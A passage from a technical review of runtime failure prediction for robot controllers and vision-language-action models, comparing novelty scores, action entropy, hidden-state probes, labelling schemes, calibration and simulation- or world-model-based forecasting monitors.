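It is also somewhat unclear what the ensembles measured. The test drives came from the earlier studies, but Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles, so the ensembles seem to have scored images from drives that other networks had steered. The members of a healthy ensemble may have disagreed because a faulty network was already letting the car drift into odd positions. That would still make a useful warning, but it would be based on the car's behavior rather than the internals of the faulty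 controller.

All three studies scored drives that went on to fail. The results show how early a warning could come, but not whether a fallback could have acted on it to prevent the failure. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier researchers using the same simulator had judged enough to avoid a failure.

### FIPER: unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions

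A monitor that scores only novelty raises false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the controller can handle, and it misses failures on familiar ones. A robot that learned to stack red blocks may stack blue ones well, because colour doesn't affect the grasp. Failures on familiar inputs include those of the faulty networks in sunshine, and a robot can also misjudge a grasp it has made many times.

FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime), the monitor built by Römer and colleagues, tries to reduce the first kind of error by requiring two warnings at once. One comes from random network distillation on the policy's internal encoding of its camera images and the robot's position. The other comes from the actions. At each planning step, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the proposed positions of the robot's hand into bins for each future step, and adds up the entropies:

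*s* = Σᵢ *Ĥ*(*a*ᵢ⁽¹⁾, …, *a*ᵢ⁽ᴮ⁾),

where *a*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ to *a*ᵢ⁽ᴮ⁾ are the *B* proposals for future step *i* and *Ĥ* is their estimated entropy.

Entropy is a better warning signal than variance when several actions are good. Suppose four of eight samples put the hand 10 centimetres to the left and four put it 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is 100 square centimetres, but with bins 2 centimetres wide the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight samples are instead spread evenly from 7 centimetres left to 7 centimetres right, the variance falls to 21 square centimetres and the entropy rises to 3 bits. Only entropy is higher for the second policy, which has no clear plan, than for the first, which has two. Entropy still rises somewhat when there are several good actions, since a free choice among three equally good blocks can add as much as 1.6 bits.

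FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. Using single steps let brief oddities set off alarms in most successful runs. Summing over the whole run delayed alarms, and Römer and colleagues found that it detected failures largely because failed runs last longer.

The researchers tested five tasks. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place, and real ones folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. To provoke failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. The thresholds came from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one.

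FIPER detected 91% of failures, raising its first alarm on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length. It also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best of four earlier methods. FIPER's score ranged from 0.66 on the sorting task to 0.96 on the chair task.

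The false-alarm rate looks high for thresholds meant to let through 1–10%. The headline results use a separate threshold for each moment of the run, which gives a successful run many chances to cross one, and the paper's bound on false alarms does not cover this version. A version it does cover cut false alarms to 16%, but caught 72% of failures and raised its alarms 47% of the way through the run. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and type of threshold that scored best across all five tasks, so FIPER's settings depended on examples of failure even though its scores do not.

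Requiring both warnings helps mainly by preventing false alarms. When either warning was enough to raise an alarm, the main version of FIPER caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs. Requiring both also delays the alarms. In the rope task, the action score alone raised its alarms 13% of the way through, while FIPER raised them at 33% and was slightly more accurate. Across all tasks, the action score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, and adding the second signal raised that by 0.04.

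Römer and colleagues also compared successful runs in altered scenes with failed runs in familiar ones. Both of FIPER's scores were higher on average for the failed runs, which suggests that the scores track something closer to failure than to novelty. However, a third of successful runs still set off the alarm.

### Shaking the weights of a large model

Römer and colleagues did not test FIPER on VLAs. Lee and Har later tried its two scores separately on one, π0.5, and compared them with a new disagreement score. A true ensemble of VLAs is expensive because each member is a very large network. Lee and Har make cheap substitutes by adding a small random change to some of the model's weight matrices:

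Δ*W* = (*σ*/√*d*) *AB*ᵀ.

*A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers, *d* is the number of inputs to the layer, and *σ* sets the strength of the change. The monitor runs the original model and four altered copies on the same observation, with the same starting noise, and averages the variance of their proposed actions. Only the original controls the robot. Because the noise is the same, their actions can differ only because their weights differ, so the variance should exclude variation that arises because several actions are good.

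The test used 6,000 runs on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. The new score had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.843 for FIPER's action entropy, 0.814 for plain variance over repeated samples, and 0.736 for random network distillation. The new score beat repeated sampling in all 12 groups of tasks, which supports the case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A single altered copy did nearly as well as four, with an AUROC of 0.852.

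Novelty scores performed inconsistently. Random network distillation scored 0.968 in one group of tasks but 0.542 in another. A score based on the distance to the nearest of several cluster centres fell as low as 0.362, so failed runs usually looked more familiar than successful ones. But when a real robot arm trained with a green cup had to pick up a black one, random network distillation came first with 0.948, ahead of the new score's 0.862. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked in a single, constrained task. The test had only 30 successes and 20 failures, so chance could also partly explain the ranking.

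The random changes only roughly approximate the effect of limited data. The formula for epistemic uncertainty varies the weights only in ways the training data allow, while Lee and Har change them in random directions, including ones the data had ruled out. The score therefore also reflects the model's general sensitivity to changes in its weights, and the right strength, *σ*, has to be found by trial. For π0.5 the best *σ* was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 already gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har used 10 failed runs to help find the value for the real arm. Someone with no failures to test on would not have known that the simulation setting was wrong.

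## Probes trained on the controller's hidden states

With recordings of failed runs, engineers can train a monitor on failures instead of on departures from normal operation. They fit a small network, called a probe, that takes the controller's hidden activations and predicts whether the run will fail, leaving the controller unchanged. Unlike a novelty score, a probe can learn which unfamiliar scenes are harmless. But engineers have to collect and label the failures, and whether the probe predicts a failure or only recognises one that has already begun depends largely on the labels.

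### From recorded runs to a score

The basic method comes from *SAFE*, which ran three VLAs 50 times on each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and recorded the activations at every planning step. The models failed in 15% to 46% of these runs, so *SAFE* did not need to induce failures. Each run got a single label, *y* = 1 for a failure or *y* = 0 for a success. *SAFE* reserved three randomly chosen tasks for testing and trained the probe on 60% of the runs from the other seven, or 210 runs per model.

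The designer of a probe must also choose which layer it reads. SAFE reads the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into actions. VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues' probe, reads layer 18 of π0.5 and layer 16 of GR00T-N1.7. Neither team compared layers systematically, so their results do not show which layer gives the best warning.

A layer produces a separate list of numbers for each token (a small piece of input or output, such as an image patch, part of a word or part of an action). The probe needs a single list of fixed length, so engineers pool the tokens. SAFE tried the first token, the last, the average of all of them, and the first and last joined together, and kept whichever worked best on held-out runs of the training tasks. π0 refines random noise into a chunk of actions over several passes, so SAFE had to pool over the passes as well. VLA-TuG averages separately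 over the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. This keeps changes in the two camera views distinct, but averaging within a view discards most of the information about where in the image something happened.

The probe is a small network because, with thousands of activations and only 210 runs to learn from, a large one could memorise every run. SAFE's networks have one or two layers with 256 hidden units and typically train in less than a minute. The researchers also penalised large weights and counted the rarer outcome more heavily in training.

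SAFE comes in two forms. The simpler one scores each step's pooled activations *e* on their own and adds up the results:

*s*ₜ = Σ_{τ≤t} σ(*g*(*e*_τ)).

Here *g* is the small network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, so the total after *t* steps lies between 0 and *t*. The training loss is

*L* = Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ Σₜ (*t* − *s*ₜ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) Σₜ *s*ₜ],

which pushes the total towards *t* in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. If the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at four successive steps, the score goes 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1. It can never fall, so one suspicious moment stays on the record even if the robot recovers.

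The other form is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which can fall again, and it trains on the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes:

*L* = −Σᵢ Σₜ [*y*ᵢ log *s*ₜ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *s*ₜ)].

(The paper prints this without the minus sign, which would reward wrong answers.)

Both forms can appear to detect failure when they are only tracking elapsed time. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. The summed score is especially prone to this problem because it grows at every step. SAFE therefore compares all runs of a task at the length of that task's shortest run. With this adjustment, the two forms reached average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on held-out tasks across four simulated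 tests. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the summed form scored 0.87 on tasks seen in training and 0.64 on new ones.

### A shared region for failures

SAFE plotted the activations of π0-FAST using t-SNE, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and tries to keep similar lists close together. Steps from failed runs gathered in one region regardless of the task, which gave reason to expect one probe to work across tasks. Because t-SNE had no access to the outcomes, the labels could not have produced this grouping. In one example, the points stayed outside the region while the run went well and entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

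*SAFE* takes the shared region as a sign that VLAs have general, high-level knowledge of success and failure, but the region may just reflect one common way of failing. When π0-FAST fails in LIBERO, its actions usually become unstable, and the arm swings into odd positions and out of the camera's view. Images without the arm have something in common whatever the task, which could explain the shared region.

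The other models fit this interpretation. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in place, at different points in different runs, and its failures form small clusters scattered across the plot. On the real arm, where the tasks were more varied, successes and failures showed no clear separation. The activations can still carry a failure signal when the plot shows no distinct failure region, because a two-dimensional plot loses much of their detail. SAFE's summed form still reached an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out tasks with OpenVLA.

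Some of the early warnings also have little to do with what the robot has done. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the probe is probably responding to the task or the starting position. If a model usually fails when it has to put a pot on a stove, the probe can predict failure from the presence of the pot and the stove. Such a warning would help an operator decide whether to let the robot try, but not when to step in during the run.

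### Four ways to label a failed run

The outcome of a run does not show when it went wrong, so whoever trains a probe must choose how to label each step of a failed run. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four labeling schemes for VLA-TuG. All four assign 0 to every step of a successful run, but they treat failed runs differently, as the table shows. The window is about the last 2.4 seconds before the failure onset, and "omitted" means that the probe does not train on those steps.

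| Scheme | Before the window | In the window | After the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 1 | 1 | omitted |
| Onset | 0 | 1 | omitted |
| Post-onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole trajectory (SAFE's scheme) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a robot knocks over a cup 12 seconds into a 20-second run. The pre-onset scheme labels the first 12 seconds as failure and ignores the rest. The post-onset scheme labels everything from 9.6 seconds on as failure, so more than three-quarters of its failure examples come from after the cup has fallen.

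Podolinsky and colleagues expected the pre-onset scheme to give the earliest warnings, because a probe trained on the aftermath learns what failed runs look like once they have failed. They tested this on LIBERO-10, with the camera's view partly blocked in half the runs, and on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a benchmark with larger changes from training. Their measure is the area under the curve of early detection rate against false-alarm rate, for false-alarm rates up to 40%. Perfect early detection scores 100. A monitor that picked runs at random and raised an alarm at their first step would score 20. These are the averages on held-out tasks:

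| Scheme | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Onset | 45.4 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Post-onset | 50.2 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Whole trajectory | 52.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |

"New combinations" are tasks that pair a familiar skill with something familiar, such as an object or destination, that it was not paired with in training. "New skills" are tasks whose basic movement, such as pushing a button, was missing from training.

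On LIBERO-X, the pre-onset scheme helped more the further the test tasks were from the training tasks. It was barely ahead of two of the other schemes on new tasks of a familiar kind, but it was the only scheme clearly better than random picking on new skills. The LIBERO-10 results are much less clear. With π0.5, the whole-trajectory scheme scored highest, but scores varied so much with the choice of held-out task (a standard deviation of 21 points for the pre-onset scheme) that the ranking means little.

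The most informative comparison is between pre-onset and whole-trajectory labels. The two are identical up to the onset, so any difference in results must come from training on the steps after it. In 37% of LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object, on average 5.8 seconds into the run. If such a run lasts 60 seconds, about 90% of its steps come after the mistake. These steps are probably easy to tell from steps in successful runs, and they can dominate the training without teaching the probe anything about the first six seconds.

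### "Will it fail?" and "Is it failing?"

*FailureSpot* argues against labeling the early, normal part of a failed run as failure, because the robot behaves then as it does in successful runs. Its own labels switch to 1 when the robot first clearly deviates from the task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck, and back to 0 if the robot recovers and completes the task. A successful run can therefore contain steps labeled as failure.

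The two teams are addressing different questions, which is why this seems to contradict the VLA-TuG result, where the scheme closest to FailureSpot's did worst on LIBERO-X. FailureSpot's labels mark whether the robot is failing now, while pre-onset labels mark whether the run will fail. An early label of 1 is not a mistake when the goal is to predict whether the run will fail. If 100 runs pass through the same state and 30 of them later fail, the 30 ones and 70 zeros train the probe towards a score of 0.3, which is the correct risk. The labels are noisy in that a probe needs many runs to average them out, and robot data sets are small.

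FailureSpot's main measure, the AUROC over individual steps, also reflects the paper's research question. It uses the same labels, so a high score two seconds before the robot misses its grasp counts against the probe. A high score at that moment would be the most useful one for a monitor that has to leave time for a fallback controller.

FailureSpot's more lasting contribution may be its way of saving labels. Marking the onset means going through each recording frame by frame, so the researchers first train the probe on free, automatic labels computed from the actions. One component is the disagreement between successive plans,

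*c*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ ‖*a*ₜ₋₁^(K+j) − *a*ₜ^(j)‖,

where the robot carries out the first *K* actions of each plan, and the sum compares the *M* actions that the old plan had left over with those the new plan proposes for the same moments. The other components measure how large the actions are. The researchers then rank the recordings by how close the probe's scores are to 0.5, have a person label only the most uncertain ones, and continue training on those. They labelled 15% of the recordings. The paper describes the budget in two ways, which work out to about 14 or about 22 runs.

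On seven held-out tasks with π0, the simpler of FailureSpot's two networks reached a step-level AUROC of 0.905. This fell to 0.783 when the researchers chose at random which runs to label, and to 0.801 when they replaced the automatic labels with the outcomes of the runs. So the way runs are chosen and the automatic labels both seem to matter, at least with π0.

However, a probe trained only on the automatic labels had an AUROC of 0.307, far worse than guessing. π0 typically fails by repeating the same useless grasp, and its successive plans agree closely during these repeats, so the disagreement signal probably fell when it should have risen. Perhaps the first stage still taught the network which activations vary together, and a few correct labels were enough to reverse the sign of its predictions. OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. With it, the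 same network reached only 0.630 over steps and 0.503 over whole runs, which is no better than chance.

### The score as a value function

A probe can estimate the probability that a run will fail. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, judge probes by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 or 0). The expected score is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time from some state, predicting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while an overconfident 0.9 gives 0.25.

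They apply this at every step of a run and show that the best possible prediction is the expected outcome given everything so far. This is the controller's value function if the reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. Most VLAs come without a value estimate, but a probe can learn one afterwards from recorded runs.

The practical benefit is a different way to train. SAFE compares the score at every step directly with the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues make that comparison only at the last step, and train each earlier score to match the one after it:

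*L* = Σ_{t<T} (*f*(*h*ₜ) − *f*⁻(*h*ₜ₊₁))² + (*f*(*h*_T) − *y*)².

The probe's output *f*(*h*ₜ) is the predicted chance of success given the run up to step *t*. *f*⁻ is a copy of the probe that stays fixed between periodic updates, so the training targets don't shift every time the probe changes.

Temporal-difference training lets the probe use what it learned from other runs that passed through the same state. Suppose 20 runs pass through a state in which the gripper holds a cup at a slight angle, and 15 of them succeed. Only one of the 20 reached that state through an unusual grasp, and that run failed. A probe trained only on outcomes would give the unusual grasp a success probability of 0, while one trained with temporal differences would give it about 0.75, the estimate for the state it led to. The second estimate is better if only the cup's angle affects what happens next, and worse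 if the unusual grasp also left the cup about to slip in a way the activations don't show.

Temporal-difference training improved the predicted probabilities more consistently than the ranking of runs. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared it with SAFE's original training, using SAFE's recurrent network on held-out tasks in six combinations of model and benchmark. It improved the Brier score in five of the six. In the test on a real Franka arm, where half the runs were failures by design, it improved the score from 0.288, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, to 0.215. The AUROC rose in three of the six tests (from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 in LIBERO) and fell in the other three. With a simple network that scores each step separately, temporal-difference training gave a lower AUROC than ordinary training on outcomes in all six.

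AUROC and the Brier score can diverge because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but could make the Brier score much worse. A monitor that raises an alarm above a threshold set from past runs mainly needs to order the scores well, while a decision module that weighs the downside of switching against the chance of failure also needs accurate probabilities.

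Temporal-difference training also works without hidden states. A recurrent network given only OpenVLA's action probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out LIBERO tasks, compared with 0.65 for the version given hidden states. On the Franka arm, the hidden-state version did better, with 0.68 compared with 0.57 for action probabilities.

### Naming the failure, and labelling by machine

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. Its recurrent network outputs both a failure score and a probability distribution over ten failure modes, including a failed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination, a dropped or displaced object, and no progress. A system could use the predicted mode to respond differently to a slipping cup and a frozen arm.

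VLA-TuG's predictions of the failure class beat guessing on new tasks, but not by much. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest failure modes, which left seven classes on LIBERO-X, and averaged accuracy over classes so that common failures would not dominate. At its own first alarm, VLA-TuG named the correct class for 20–26% of failures on held-out tasks, against 14% for guessing. The correct class was among its top three 56–60% of the time, against 43% for guessing. On a real arm with an unfamiliar task, its first choice was right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

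Earlier warning seems to make diagnosis somewhat less accurate. At their first alarm, probes trained on whole-trajectory labels identified the failure slightly more accurately than the pre-onset probes, with 26–30% accuracy on held-out LIBERO-X tasks. This may be only because they raised the alarm later, when more evidence was available. When given the true onset time, the pre-onset probes were at least as accurate.

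Podolinsky and colleagues generated all these labels by running Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model from Google, on each video. One pass over a failed run identified the failure mode and a rough time, another used a slowed-down clip to narrow the time to a single frame, and a final pass described what the robot was doing in every three-second window. The public data set has 3,180 simulated runs with about 288,000 sets of activations. Labelling cost about one cent per failed run and less than $50 in total, which is cheap enough that FailureSpot's savings on onset labels may matter less in future.

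Using Gemini's labels to both train and evaluate the probe is risky. If Gemini tends to place the onset too late, alarms that came after the mistake will count as early. Podolinsky and colleagues partly checked whether this would affect their results by moving every onset one and two seconds later. VLA-TuG kept its rank on LIBERO-X but lost a one-point lead on the real arm. Moving every label by the same amount does not test for mistakes about what went wrong, or for errors that are larger in some kinds of failure than in others.

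### A high AUROC on familiar scenes

A probe can reach a high AUROC by memorising scenes if the test runs closely resemble the training runs. Suppose a VLA fails from a particular starting arrangement in the training data, and the test data contain the same arrangement. The probe can then predict the failure just by recognising the arrangement. A high score on such a test is evidence that the probe works when known situations repeat, but little evidence that it would work for a robot in a new kitchen.

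Probes can perform much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. SAFE's score on the real arm fell from 0.87 to 0.64 when only the tasks changed. VLA-TuG's early-detection score on LIBERO-X fell from 67.8 on familiar tasks to 39.0 on new skills.

A probe could score well by detecting the disturbance that causes failures, without detecting how the controller responds to it. Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 runs because the two VLAs seldom failed with a clear view. Most of the failures therefore probably came from the blocked runs, and a blocked view may change the activations in a distinctive way. If the probe detects only that change, a simple check on the camera image might work as well. Testing the probe only on runs with the same obstruction, some successful and some failed, would show whether it detects more than the obstruction.

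A probe's AUROC over individual steps can also be high when most of its warnings are wrong, because few steps in a long run come shortly before a failure. Suppose 20 steps out of 1,000 call for a warning. A probe that flags 18 of these 20 and 5% of the other 980 would have a high AUROC. But it would also give 49 false warnings, so only 18 of its 67 warnings, or 27%, would be correct.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) shows this problem. It averages precision (the share of warnings that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of events that the warnings catch). A probe with a low AUPRC can still be useful. Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the share of steps that call for a warning, which is 0.02 in this example, so a value of 0.3 would be far better than chance. However, a probe with that score would still give an operator too many false warnings to act on each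 one.

### Reading a signal and finding a cause

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about failure, but not that the controller uses this information or that the activity the probe reads helps cause the failure. For example, when π0-FAST's arm has swung out of view, the encoding of the camera image changes, and a probe can detect the change. That change is a consequence of the earlier actions that moved the arm out of view.

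The same caution applies to SAFE's claim about a VLA's knowledge of success and failure. The activations encode the scene, the instruction and the planned movement. A probe trained on a few hundred labelled runs can learn from the labels which combinations tend to end in failure, even if nothing in the VLA represents failure. A useful comparison would be a probe on a separate vision network that receives images of the same scene but does not control the robot. If that probe predicted failure equally well, the controller's hidden states would have added nothing beyond what the images provide.

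To find a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the outcome changes. They could run the same task from the same start with and without the suspicious pattern, and compare the difference with the effect of random changes of the same size, since any disturbance can alter what a robot does. The corrections Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated after VLA-TuG's alarms moved the arm or the wrist camera, so they do not test whether the activations behind the alarms caused anything.

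A probe's score is also hard to interpret, because it mixes thousands of activations into one number. A *sparse autoencoder* can make the activations easier to read. This is a network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at what the robot is doing when a given pattern is active. If a pattern that accompanies a gripper closing on empty air regularly appeared before failures, an engineer would know what to fix. Podolinsky and colleagues cite work from 2026 that found readable patterns in VLAs and used them to steer the robot, though a person specified in advance when to intervene. A readable pattern can still be a by-product, so it needs the same experiments as any other before anyone treats it as a cause.

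A probe can give a useful alarm without detecting the cause of a failure, as long as it detects a by-product that appears early and reliably. But that by-product may stop accompanying the failure when conditions change. For example, a probe might detect that π0-FAST has lost control because the arm leaves the camera's view. With a wider camera angle, the arm would stay in view and the probe would miss the failure.

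## Forecasts made by running the controller forward in a model

A probe learns from past runs which activations tend to come before a failure. A monitor can also predict what the controller will do by running a copy of it in a model of its surroundings. If the simulated future breaks the safety condition, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor in the RADICS traffic test worked this way.

Starting from the current state *s*₀, the monitor repeats two calculations,

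*a*ₖ = *π*(*s*ₖ) and *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ),

where *π* is the copied controller and *f* is the model. It checks every simulated state up to a horizon of *H* steps.

Running the controller forward in a model requires more access than a black-box monitor has and less than a probe needs. The monitor must query the controller about states that haven't occurred, so a log of past actions is not enough. But it never reads the activations, so a supplier could deliver a copy of the controller as a sealed program. Controllers with a memory, such as recurrent networks, are harder to simulate because the copy has to start with the same memory as the original. VLAs plan a chunk of actions at a time, and a monitor can simulate those actions without a copy, but no further ahead.

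### How far ahead a simulation can go

Simulating *N* possible futures of *H* steps each takes about

*N* × *H* × (*c*_π + *c*_f)

of computing time, where *c*_π is the time for one query to the controller and *c*_f the time for one step of the model. For a large VLA the queries alone can be too slow. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured 67 milliseconds per query for π0.5 on a data-centre GPU. If the robot plans once a second, simulating 20 futures of ten seconds each takes 200 queries, or about 13 seconds when they run one after another. Running them in parallel helps, but 20 futures may still be too few. If 5% of the possible futures end in failure, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 does.

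One way to save time is to simulate only futures that differ in kind. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), the FOREWARN system samples many action sequences from the policy, groups them into six types of behaviour and simulates those.

The model's errors also limit the horizon. Suppose each step of the model adds an error of up to *ε*, and the system multiplies any existing error by up to *L*. The total error then obeys

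*e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *L* *e*ₖ + *ε*.

With *ε* at 1 millimetre, the largest possible errors are:

| *L* | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.6 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 30 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 164 mm |

The controller also affects *L*, because the copy chooses its actions from the slightly wrong simulated state. An arm that steers towards a fixed target corrects small errors, which keeps *L* below 1. Small errors grow when a cup is balanced on the edge of a shelf, so forecasts are least reliable near such tipping points, where many failures begin.

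Predicting the whole horizon at once avoids the repeated steps, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared three networks that predicted the path of a simulated pusher over 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds, from its recorded commands. Chaining one-step predictions gave an average error of 0.0100 in standardised units, while predicting all 32 steps directly gave 0.0226. A network that also received the pusher's recent positions and commands had the lowest error, 0.0022. The case was easy because each command was a target position and a low-level controller pulled the pusher towards it.

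### Neural predictive monitoring

Neural predictive monitoring, which dates from 2019, does the simulation before deployment. Engineers sample many states and use a slow, accurate tool to label each one by whether the system can reach an unsafe state from it within the horizon. They then train a network to give the same answers immediately. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) explains that checking the future exactly at every step would generally be too slow for real systems.

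The right labelling tool depends on the system. If each state has only one possible future, a single simulation is enough to label it. If there are many possible futures, a reachability tool computes a region that contains all of them, and usually also some states the system cannot reach. The system may therefore be safe even when this region overlaps the unsafe states, but Cairoli and colleagues label such cases unsafe. For systems with random behaviour, engineers can estimate the probability of a violation from many simulated runs.

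The controller is part of the simulated system, so the labels apply only to that controller. Retraining it could change which states lead to a violation, and the monitor would then need new labels. Once trained, the monitor no longer queries the controller and needs only the current state, like a black-box monitor.

Real systems seldom measure their full state, so *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) trains monitors on short sequences of noisy, incomplete measurements. For a helicopter model with 28 variables, the monitor received only the altitude and predicted whether the altitude would fall below zero within five steps. The paper compares an end-to-end design, which predicts directly from the measurements, with a two-step design, which first reconstructs the full states and then classifies them. The two parts of the second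 design are trained together in a final round.

Both designs also reject answers that are likely to be wrong. Conformal prediction gives each answer two scores based on how well it fits a set of calibration examples, and a simple classifier learns which scores tend to go with mistakes. In tests on six simulated systems, the end-to-end monitors rejected 11% of answers on average and the two-step monitors rejected 9%. Before rejections, the two-step design was 99.8% accurate on the helicopter and 98.4% on an inverted pendulum, while the end-to-end design was 99.6% and 96.3% accurate. The end-to-end design rejected 27% of answers on the pendulum.

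In 10,000 pendulum test cases, the two-step monitor failed to predict 91 violations. The rejection rule caught 81 of these errors and nearly all of the false alarms, but it rejected about 1,000 answers to do so, some 860 of which were correct. If a decision module switches to the fallback whenever an answer is rejected, most of those switches will be unnecessary.

Cairoli and colleagues reduced rejections by labelling some of the cases the monitor was unsure about and retraining on them. One round lowered the average rejection rates to 8% and 6%, but the formal guarantee no longer held because the calibration examples didn't match the test cases. The monitors are fast enough for almost any use, since a verdict takes less than a microsecond and computing the scores for the rejection rule takes up to 2 milliseconds.

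An accuracy of 99% here means 99% agreement with the simulator. If the simulator models the friction in a joint incorrectly, the network will learn the simulator's incorrect results just as accurately. The test systems were also small, with horizons of 1 to 20 steps, and two were biological models (a neuron and a set of enzyme reactions). The results don't show that the method would work for a VLA, whose state includes everything in front of the camera.

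### Futures that split into distinct outcomes

A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight. If turning right is illegal and the other choices are safe, a single forecast for all three is of little use. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents GenQPM, which makes a separate forecast for each outcome.

GenQPM predicts a safety margin. For the rule that the car must stay more than 5 units of distance from another vehicle, the margin is

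*ρ* = minₜ (*d*ₜ − 5),

where *d*ₜ is the distance between them at step *t*. A negative margin means a violation. GenQPM trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate possible trajectories from the current state. It sorts these by outcome and computes an interval of likely margins for each. Finally, it adjusts the intervals on recorded runs so that each should contain the true margin at least 90% of the time.

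For the rule banning right turns, the separate intervals had a combined width of 7.4, compared with 15.4 for a single interval, and GenQPM always identified the unsafe turn. The benefit disappeared when the outcomes had similar margins. For the rule about keeping a distance from the other car, the separate intervals were 18% wider in total than a single one. When an agent navigated around obstacles, some rarely used routes got infinitely wide intervals because the model had generated too few examples of them. Such intervals don't overstate certainty, but they don't help in choosing a route.

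Cairoli and colleagues report how often GenQPM's intervals contained the true margin. They report no accuracy or rejection rate because GenQPM doesn't produce yes-or-no verdicts. When GenQPM was given the correct way to sort trajectories, the intervals contained the true margin between 86% and nearly 100% of the time for individual outcomes, with a few outcomes slightly below the 90% target. A decision module could treat an interval that includes zero as a rejected answer, and it could rule out the right turn without stopping the car.

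### World models for robot arms

To simulate a robot arm in a kitchen, a physics simulator would need the shape, weight and friction of every object within reach. A *world model* is a network that instead learns from recordings to predict what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Monitors usually predict in its *latent space*, predicting an encoding of the next image rather than the image itself. This saves computation and leaves out irrelevant visual detail, but it may also omit something important.

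Three monitors from 2026 use such forecasts in different ways. All three simulate actions that the policy has already proposed, rather than running a copy of the policy, so they forecast only a short way ahead.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that resembles a probe. At each planning step, the world model V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the encoding that should follow from the proposed actions. A second network takes the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score. It was trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures. The monitor's AUROC was 0.89 on LIBERO-Long, 0.84 on four longer tasks and 0.76 on household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps. SAFE's recurrent probe scored 0.91, 0.82 and 0.72 on the same tests. Like SAFE's own AUROCs, these figures do not account for when the alarms came.

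CheckVLA, by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, compares the forecast with what happens. While a robot carries out a chunk of actions, its policy usually receives no new images, so it cannot react if an object slips. CheckVLA's world model predicts the next few encodings, and the monitor measures the distance *d* between each prediction and the encoding of the real image. It then scales this distance by what is normal in successful runs,

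*d̃* = (*d* − *μ*) / *σ*,

and a small network looks for differences that persist or grow. Each new image restarts the forecast, which keeps errors from building up.

At a target false-alarm rate of 5% per run, CheckVLA caught 77.9% of failures in time in simulated kitchens. A version that ignored the actions caught 48.6%, and one that received the wrong actions caught 37.9%. The actions matter because they help determine whether an image is a sign of trouble. A cup resting on the table, for example, is expected before a lift but not after one. However, CheckVLA can respond only once something has started to go wrong.

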